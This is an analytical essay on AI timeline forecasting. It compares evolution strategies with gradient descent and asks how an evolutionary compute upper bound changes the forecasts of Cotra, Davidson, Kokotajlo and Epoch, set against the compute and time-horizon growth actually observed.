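Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to fine-tune seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For years, most researchers had assumed that ES could not cope with billions of parameters. The models had already gone through ordinary training, and fine-tuning means training them a little further for a particular purpose. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

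Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and gave each method the same number of training samples. ES did best on every model. The largest Qwen model's accuracy, at 7 billion parameters, rose from 31.2% to 66.8% with ES and to 55.1% with the better of the other two. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES and to only 0.5% with GRPO. In most cases ES needed less than 20% of the samples to match the reinforcement-learning methods.

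Evolution strategies used 30 copies of the model per step for 500 steps, or 15,000 copies in all. That is far fewer than the number of parameters, and it would be too few to work if every parameter mattered separately. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions in parameter space may matter when fine-tuning a large model, but they haven't tested this explanation.

Models with higher accuracy after ES generally also had a higher best accuracy after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.92 across the seven models. Much of this correlation probably reflects how capable each model was to begin with.

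In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a faster way to run ES on graphics processors. It builds each random change from two thin tables of numbers instead of one large one, so the processor can run many copies of the model together. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, running each on one processor for the same time. ES reached 35% accuracy and GRPO reached 23%.

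In that time ES generated about 630,000 answers and GRPO about 59,000. ES needs less memory, so it could run 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could run 64. ES had used fewer samples in the earlier study. Here it used more but still made better use of the hardware, so the ratio between the methods depends on the unit used to compare them.

The follow-up work is mixed. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for relying mostly on one dataset and for not analysing thoroughly how models degrade as training continues. Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network loses earlier abilities while learning something new. If a developer has to restore those abilities afterwards, the Countdown results understate the compute ES needs. An earlier experiment, described in *ESSAM* (2026), used a genetic algorithm to fine-tune part of another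 language model. Genetic algorithms are closer to natural selection than ES is, but this one usually did worse than Adam, a common form of gradient descent.

Evolution strategies are also still improving. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, found a way to score one copy for each random direction instead of two. Given the same time, their version did better than the original EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings and significantly worse in none. The models had up to 14 billion parameters.

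### Training a language model from scratch

Fine-tuning begins with a model that gradient descent has already trained, using far more compute than the fine-tuning does. Small random changes to such a model often leave it working, and some improve it. A network that starts with random numbers lacks this advantage, so training from scratch is the better comparison for N and E.

Sarkar and colleagues tried this with a small model, six layers deep and 256 units wide, trained to predict the next character of a text. With 1,048,576 copies per step, ES reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Using only two copies per step gave much worse results than using more, whereas 30 had been enough to fine-tune models a thousand times the size.

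The two models had different designs, and the ES model used 8-bit integers while the Transformer used 32-bit floating-point numbers. The Transformer was also trained with plain gradient descent, which usually works less well for Transformers than Adam does. A stronger baseline would probably have increased the ratio.

The difference in arithmetic is also larger than the difference in GPU-hours. Each of the million copies must read at least one passage per step, while backpropagation on 16 passages takes about as much arithmetic as reading 48. If the passages are equally long, ES did more than 20,000 times as much arithmetic per step, though in a format that processors handle faster.

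### How stable the ratio is

| Experiment | Parameters | Unit | ES relative to the gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion | training samples | less than 0.2 in most cases |
| Simulated control, Salimans and colleagues | several thousand | time steps | 0.3 to 7.9 |
| Language model from scratch, Sarkar and colleagues | about 5 million | GPU-hours | 180 |
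| Digits from scratch, Zhang and colleagues | 3.3 million | network computation | 90,000 |

The ratio varies by more than five orders of magnitude and is smallest for the largest networks. The worst-case theory would suggest the opposite if only the number of parameters mattered. The kind of feedback explains the pattern better. ES is competitive when the gradient-based method has to estimate its direction from rewards, but falls far behind when backpropagation can calculate that direction exactly. The starting point also matters, since fine-tuning may involve only a few important directions.

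The ratio varies less within one kind of problem. It varied by a factor of 26 across the six control tasks, which is small on the scale of the evolutionary estimates.

The two requirements can also stay closely related while their ratio changes. Developers usually increase the training data roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, d, so the compute for gradient descent grows with d². If ES needs d times as much, its compute grows with d³. A task that requires a network ten times larger would then take 100 times as much compute by gradient descent and 1,000 times as much by ES. For each order of magnitude that ES's requirement rises, gradient descent's would rise by two thirds of an order. If the number of directions that matter stayed the same as networks grew, the two requirements would grow in proportion.

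For the illustrative forecaster, a response of 0.35, as in the control tasks, corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5, and a response of two thirds corresponds to about 0.9. Both correlations are far above the 0.1 to 0.25 that the evidence from algorithms outside machine learning supported.

### What carries over to biological evolution

These higher figures compare two ways of training much the same network on the same task, so both methods face nearly all the same difficulties. ES also closely resembles gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues imitated ES by adding noise to the gradient, and Sarkar and colleagues proved that, with small enough changes, the average ES step approaches the true gradient as the network grows. Natural selection should be less efficient than ES at following a gradient because it doesn't average thousands of offspring into a single parent. However, it may be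 better at exploring designs that no small step would reach.

Biological evolution also had a larger task. The researchers chose the network's design, the score and the training examples, and ES adjusted only the parameters. Evolution had to find body plans, senses and ways of learning as well, and each animal then learned during its own life. But a genome has far fewer parameters than a brain has connections. If the extra compute needed to search without gradients depends on the size of the genome, evolution may have needed much less of it than a comparison based on the size of the brain would suggest.

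The experiments support one fairly general link between N and E. If ES counts as evolutionary search, then evolutionary search can do anything gradient descent can, using roughly d times as much compute. With d copies, one per parameter, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.7 with the true gradient. In the digit experiment, gradient descent worked well even though the gradients from two random batches of images had a correlation of only 0.39 with each other. Suppose neural networks needed 10^30 FLOP and had 10^15 parameters, about as many as the brain has connections on high estimates. ES could do the same job with around 10^45 FLOP.

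So if even the best evolutionary search needed 10^60 FLOP, neural networks of that size could hardly need less than 10^45. This strongly supports answering yes to the commenter's question, but only for a figure that describes the *best* evolutionary search. The published estimates include waste that a better search would avoid, so they could be far above that minimum. The evolutionary figure also sets only a lower limit on what such networks need. For example, a figure of 10^41 would imply that they need at least 10^26 FLOP.

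For existing evolutionary estimates, the machine-learning evidence supports choosing a correlation near the top of the 0.1–0.25 range, or perhaps slightly above it. A correlation of 0.5 would require the difficulty of a task for natural selection to track its difficulty for gradient descent about as closely as it did for ES on the control tasks. That seems unlikely given how much else evolution had to find.

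## How published forecasts have used upper bounds, and how they have fared

The best-known forecasts use an estimate of evolution's compute as one hypothesis among several or as a point on a scale. These uses are simpler than setting a correlation between the compute evolution used and the compute neural networks need, which none of these forecasts does. Later forecasters mostly replaced the evolutionary figure with upper bounds based on machines. Raising the figure from 10^41 to 10^60 FLOP has very different effects on different forecasts.

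### Cotra's weighted average

Cotra gave each of her six hypotheses a weight. The weights and medians below come from Epoch AI's summary. The last two columns show Cotra's assumptions about how quickly and how far better algorithms would reduce each compute requirement.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median with 2020 methods | Time to halve | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 FLOP | 3.5 years | 2 orders |
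| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 3 years | 2 orders |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 3 years | 3 orders |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 orders |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2 years | 4 orders |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 orders |
| None of these is enough | 10% | | | |

The three neural-network hypotheses assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in the horizon, which is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A short horizon is up to about 17 minutes of experience, a medium one up to about 12 days, and a long one up to about 30 years. Evaluating each change takes more computation when the horizon is longer, so the median estimates rise by two or three orders of magnitude from one range to the next. The genome hypothesis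 also assumes a long horizon, but its network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra also adjusted the biological figures using evidence from machines. She set her median for the lifetime hypothesis four orders of magnitude above the computation a brain does in thirty years, partly to allow for nature's usual advantage over engineered devices. She also did so because a lower figure would have implied a substantial chance of getting transformative AI from a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, and no run of that size had produced it.

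To convert her compute estimates into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, reaching 50% in 2052. When she released the draft, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

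A rough calculation fits Karnofsky's statement that the evolution hypothesis alone gives about a 50% chance this century. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $4.6 million, or 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar. If hardware became a million times cheaper, a dollar would buy 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If the American economy grows at 3% a year, 1% of it will be about $2 trillion in 2100, which would buy roughly 10^35 FLOP. By then better algorithms would have reduced the median evolutionary requirement from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP. The largest affordable run would fall short of that median by a factor of ten, which is close given the uncertainty.

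### Cotra's forecast with an evolutionary figure of 10^60

If the evolutionary figure were 10^60, the requirement in 2100 would be 10^55 FLOP, twenty orders of magnitude more than would be available. The evolution hypothesis has a weight of 10% and about an even chance of success by 2100, so it contributes about five percentage points to the 78% probability for that year. Without them, the probability would be about 73%. The probability for 2050 would hardly change, because the evolutionary requirement is far too large to meet by then with either figure.

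The effect is small because the forecast is a weighted average, in which moving the centre of one hypothesis leaves the others where they were. Cotra in effect treated the evolutionary figure as irrelevant to the neural-network estimates. But she might well have changed the weights if she had calculated an evolutionary figure of 10^60. She kept only a 10% probability that the requirement exceeds all six hypotheses, partly because the highest of them already allows for so much compute. If that 10% became 20%, and the weights of the six hypotheses shrank in proportion, the forecast's probability would fall to about 42% for 2050 and 65% for 2100.

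A correlation would matter more. With a correlation of 0.1, the illustrative forecaster's estimate for neural networks rises by about 1.4 orders of magnitude when evolution's requirement goes from 10^41 to 10^60. In Cotra's projection, spending has reached its limit and algorithms have stopped improving by around 2050, so affordable compute grows by only about 36% a year and each extra order of magnitude takes seven or eight years. The median date would therefore move from 2052 to the early 2060s, or past 2100 with a correlation of 0.25. These shifts are probably too large, since a figure of 10^60 would be suspect, but they show how much the forecast depends on an unstated assumption in Cotra's method.

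David Roodman, who commented on the draft, proposed connecting the hypotheses in a single model with two levels of training, in a passage quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. The inner level adjusts one network's parameters, as an animal learns while it grows up. The outer level searches for a good design, as evolution and AI researchers do, and each step of that search requires an inner training run. The total compute is the number of designs tried multiplied by the compute needed to try each one. In this model, a higher estimate of evolution's compute would raise the estimate for AI if the reason were that good designs are rare, but not if it were only that animals are an inefficient way to test them.

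A commenter in the same discussion defended Cotra's approach by interpreting each weight as the probability that the first transformative system anyone can afford will be of a particular kind. On that reading, her distribution is an estimate of M, the quantity an evolutionary bound applies to.

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, objected in 2022 that the forecast's high probability for this century came from assuming many more decades of fast progress in hardware and algorithms. Karnofsky answered on Cold Takes that Cotra's report includes a more conservative calculation, in which hardware efficiency doubles every 3.5 years and improves by only four orders of magnitude. The weighted average still reaches 50% by 2100, and evolution is the only hypothesis that gives a lower probability. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist went further than Barnett and argued that the whole model amounts to little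 more than the assumption that Moore's law continues, since any procedure eventually becomes affordable if computation keeps getting cheaper.

Nostalgebraist's objection is strongest against the evolution hypothesis. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes affordable around 2050 even if hardware progress later stops, but 10^41 FLOP becomes affordable this century only if nearly all of Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms hold.

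### Davidson's even-odds point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what probability of AGI by 2036 someone should assign if they had been in isolation since AI research began in 1956. Each year, this person hears how many researchers and how much computation the field is using, and that it has not yet produced AGI.

Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Under this rule, the chance that a trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2). With one trial a year since 1956, this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years, because it assigns a 50% chance to success on the first trial. He therefore kept the general form of the rule and looked for a more sensible starting probability.

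In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run, and biology supplies the starting probability. Davidson assumed that AGI would not arrive before developers could run a program as demanding as a brain for two weeks, since they would need about that long to test it. At 10^15 FLOP per second this takes 10^21 FLOP. He then chose the starting probability so that the chance of success reaches 50% when the largest run equals Cotra's evolutionary total. Let D be the number of orders of magnitude between these two amounts, g the number that training runs have already covered, and d the number they will cover by some later date. His rule then works out to approximately

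chance of AGI by that date = d / (D + g + d).

D is 20, of which GPT-3 had already covered about 2.7. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. He considered two possible costs for the largest training run, $100 million and $100 billion, which make d 3.3 and 6.3 respectively.

He also tried a log-uniform distribution, with 80% of the probability spread evenly from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP and 20% above. The table gives his results, followed by the same calculations with an evolutionary figure of 10^60.

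| Use of the evolutionary figure | Cost of largest run by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036, figure of 10^41 | Chance of AGI by 2036, figure of 10^60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of success by that amount | $100 million | 13% | 7% |
| Even odds of success by that amount | $100 billion | 22% | 13% |
| Top of an even spread, with 20% above | $100 million | 15% | 7% |
| Top of an even spread, with 20% above | $100 billion | 29% | 14% |

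The higher figure cuts every probability roughly in half. The effect is much larger than in Cotra's forecast because Davidson derived the probability at every amount of compute from the distance to the evolutionary figure. He didn't divide the problem by method, so his forecaster can't change the estimate for evolution without also changing the estimate for neural networks. This is close to the position of the commenter who spread probability evenly between a floor and a ceiling.

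With even odds at 10^41, the chance of success in the next order of magnitude of compute starts at 4.8% and falls to 3.2% after ten orders of magnitude without success, whereas with the even spread it rises from 4% to 6.7%. Davidson thought the even spread better suited to people who are confident that the evolutionary total would be enough. He chose even odds for his other version partly to be conservative and partly because his framework handles end-points badly.

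He measured effort in calendar years and number of researchers as well as computation, and he also allowed for AGI being impossible. His overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, and a biological figure of 10^60 would lower it only to about 7%. As with Cotra's weights, giving the biological figure a small role limits how much an error in it can change the forecast.

Davidson's cautious assumption about spending has already proved too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 essay, reports that the compute of the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year. At that rate it grows by 3.3 orders of magnitude in six years, so the increase that Davidson's low-spending case allowed by 2036 would have arrived by 2026. The increase in his high-spending case would arrive around 2031.

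### Ceilings taken from machines

Kokotajlo's 2021 upper bound, about 3 × 10^35 FLOP or a trillion times GPT-3's training compute, rests on designs for machines. He described five projects that he thought would probably produce transformative AI with about that much compute. They included a greatly enlarged language model, a game-playing program trained on a huge range of games, and a simulated evolution that would need much less compute than natural evolution because it would select for intelligence directly. Relying on several unrelated methods makes the bound less sensitive to an error about any one of them. If evolution really needed 10^60 FLOP, the simulated evolution would presumably fail, but someone who treats the methods as independent would have no reason to think the other four projects less likely to work.

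Kokotajlo later recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought correct and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, and suspected that people choose the date first and the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people generally fit models to their intuitions and said it is hard to be sure of the cause. The criticism is fair for the headline date but applies less to the individual inputs, because observers can check within a few years how fast prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency are changing.

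Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, derives an upper bound from the learning curves of neural networks. Suppose a language model's predictions differ from the true pattern of human text by δ units of information per word. A judge comparing the model's writing with a person's then gains about δ units of evidence per word, so the passage needed to tell them apart has a length proportional to 1/δ. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, predict how δ falls as compute increases, and therefore how much compute would make a model's writing indistinguishable from a person's over a passage as long as, say, a scientific paper.

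This amount is an upper bound if a model that can write such papers indistinguishably from a scientist could also do the scientist's work. It is probably a generous one, because a model could do the work well without imitating anyone so exactly. Forecasters don't know how long the passage should be or how perceptive the judge should be, and putting probabilities on both gives a distribution instead of a single upper bound. In DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, δ falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so making the passage ten times as long raises the bound by between six and seven orders of magnitude.

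Unlike the evolutionary total, this is a ceiling on N, the compute needed by neural networks. It does not use the evolutionary figure and avoids the problem of reasoning from one method to another, but it assumes that the learning curves continue far beyond the range where anyone has measured them.

More recent forecasters have mostly stopped using a ceiling of either kind. GATE, Epoch's 2025 model of AI and economic growth, takes the compute needed for full automation as an input, and a user who trusts the evolutionary figure could apply it there by hand. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's current group, extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, so its forecast does not depend on how much compute evolution used. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the group's members guess that AI will start to seriously speed up its own development once it can handle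 tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months.

### Why Cotra's dates now look late

Alexander judges that a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible. He puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, apart from people who expect present methods to fail. Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Nobody has yet built transformative AI, so the forecast's date can only be compared with current expectations, which could also be wrong. Its inputs are a better test because the actual growth rates are now known.

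In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch's data. That model added the possibility that AI would accelerate its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's findings also apply to Cotra's report. The useful quantity is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Actual |
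|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Physical compute in the largest runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives the forecast growth factor for physical compute, about 2.8, which was close to the actual figure. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, and missed mainly because they didn't account for longer training runs. Their larger error was in forecasting algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

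Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained later networks until they matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system because researchers can't aim directly at something that doesn't exist yet, as they can at a narrow benchmark, and because such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

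Her adjustment explains less than a third of the error. Halving every 16 months is a gain of 68% a year, so even the study's unadjusted figure was far below the actual 200%. Later researchers found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already found most of the large savings on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, but many remained to be found in the most advanced systems.

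Starting from GPT-3, the forecast growth rate gives about 7 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in 2026, and the actual rate gives about 4 × 10^29. Both amounts are measured in FLOP used with 2020 methods. The higher amount is well past Cotra's lifetime hypothesis and within three orders of magnitude of her short-horizon one. If growth continued at 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would reach 3 × 10^34, the median of her most heavily weighted hypothesis, around 2031. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch's numbers.

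The evolution hypothesis did little to make Cotra's forecast later. If she had dropped it, along with the 10% for requirements above all six hypotheses, and scaled up the other weights, her probability for 2050 would have risen from 47% to nearly 59%. Her median would have moved from 2052 to about 2046, whereas correcting the growth rates would have moved it roughly twenty years earlier. Alexander reports that the estimates barely change when he keeps only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He also gives the evolutionary total as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but the difference doesn't affect his analysis.

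A faster growth rate also shows a weakness in how Cotra handled uncertainty. She gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but each growth rate a single value. Hobbhahn pointed out that this made the model overconfident, because the price of computation and the rate of algorithmic progress were uncertain too. An evolutionary ceiling on the compute requirement can't correct this error. Effective compute compounds each year, so a mistake in its growth rate makes the forecast worse over time even if the requirement is exactly right.

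Nothing that has happened so far could have refuted the upper bound. Published estimates of training compute are 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023. At a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, the largest runs of 2026 would use around 6 × 10^26 FLOP, still more than fourteen orders of magnitude below the evolutionary total of 10^41. If transformative AI arrives with far less than that total, M will turn out to be below 10^41, as the bound implies, but this won't show whether re-running evolution with 10^41 FLOP would have worked.

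### Yudkowsky's guess about GPT

In 2021, before GPT-4 existed, Yudkowsky disputed a different upper bound, the one based on neural networks. He guessed that the GPT architecture would level off soon after GPT-3, and thought that a version scaled up to match Cotra's human-sized model might behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better".

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compares GPT-4 with later models by their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's at about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over 270 times as long. The 16-hour figure is a lower limit because METR doesn't consider its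 present tasks reliable for measuring anything longer.

Yudkowsky referred to GPT-3's exact architecture and the training techniques of the time, and developers have since changed both. If he meant the whole family of models scaled up from GPT-3, he was wrong. Alexander identifies one clear break in the trend since Cotra's report, around 2024, when developers started letting models do much more computation before answering. He doesn't think it amounts to the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. Someone who disagrees could argue that the original methods did level off and that a new idea restored progress, but the scaling laws have mostly held, which is hard to reconcile with levelling off just beyond GPT-3.

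Yudkowsky argued that AI would come before the 2050s, either because neural networks succeeded sooner than Cotra thought or because someone invented a better method in the meantime. He thought the second more likely, but wrote that if AGI came as early as 2025, researchers might reach it by a path that some of them already knew, and that Cotra's model would then be wrong as well. Current expectations match his conclusion, though so far for the first reason.

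Alexander also uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, on the grounds that models that can handle tasks lasting seconds have not transformed the world. This seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, while METR's is the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next piece of text, which gives feedback almost at once, and these models can now complete tasks lasting hours. If anything, that makes the short-horizon hypothesis more plausible, although developers also use training with slower feedback. The distinction matters because the median compute requirement under the short-horizon hypothesis is five orders of magnitude below the long-horizon one.

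### What is left for a distant ceiling to do

In 2020, forecasters estimating the compute needed for human-level AI had only a few years of results from large language models. The gap between GPT-3's training compute and the estimated total compute of evolution was one of the few quantities they could calculate. Davidson used it because he had set aside detailed knowledge of how AI works. Forecasters in 2026 can see how performance has changed over more than three orders of magnitude of training compute.

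Reaching month-long tasks now requires only a short extrapolation. A working month is about 170 hours, which is between three and four doublings from 16 hours. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would pass a month in a little over a year. The trend could slow, and a model that completes month-long test tasks half the time may be much less useful in a real job. Estimates of evolution's compute don't help to resolve either uncertainty, because both concern present systems.

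Truncating the forecast at an upper bound gives the same result. Suppose a forecaster concludes from such trends that neural networks will need about 10^30 FLOP, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The forecaster then gives less than a one-in-a-million chance to a requirement above 10^41, so an upper bound there would barely change the forecast. Even with a correlation of 0.25 between this requirement and evolution's, raising evolution's from 10^41 to 10^60 would raise the estimate by only about 1.2 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.6 for the illustrative forecaster, because a forecaster who is less uncertain adjusts the estimate less.

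The evolutionary ceiling can still matter to a forecaster who doubts that present methods will be enough. If progress in neural networks levels off, past trends will no longer be a useful guide, and the forecaster will need a distribution over the compute required by methods that nobody has invented. The forecaster might, for example, put 10% of that distribution above the ceiling and spread the rest evenly between 10^27 FLOP and the ceiling.

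| Chance that present methods level off | Part of the chance of success within four more orders of magnitude that comes from new methods, ceiling of 10^41 | The same, ceiling of 10^60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 13% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 26% | 11% |

Moving the upper bound changes the total by less than one percentage point for a forecaster who is nearly sure that present methods will work, and by 15 points for one who is sure they won't. The change therefore most affects forecasters with the least confidence in neural networks, who are also the most likely to object that new methods have nothing in common with evolution.

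A reader can reject the even spread and still accept Karnofsky's argument that an affordable evolutionary route limits how late AI is likely to arrive, provided the evolutionary estimate is near 10^41 and not 10^60.
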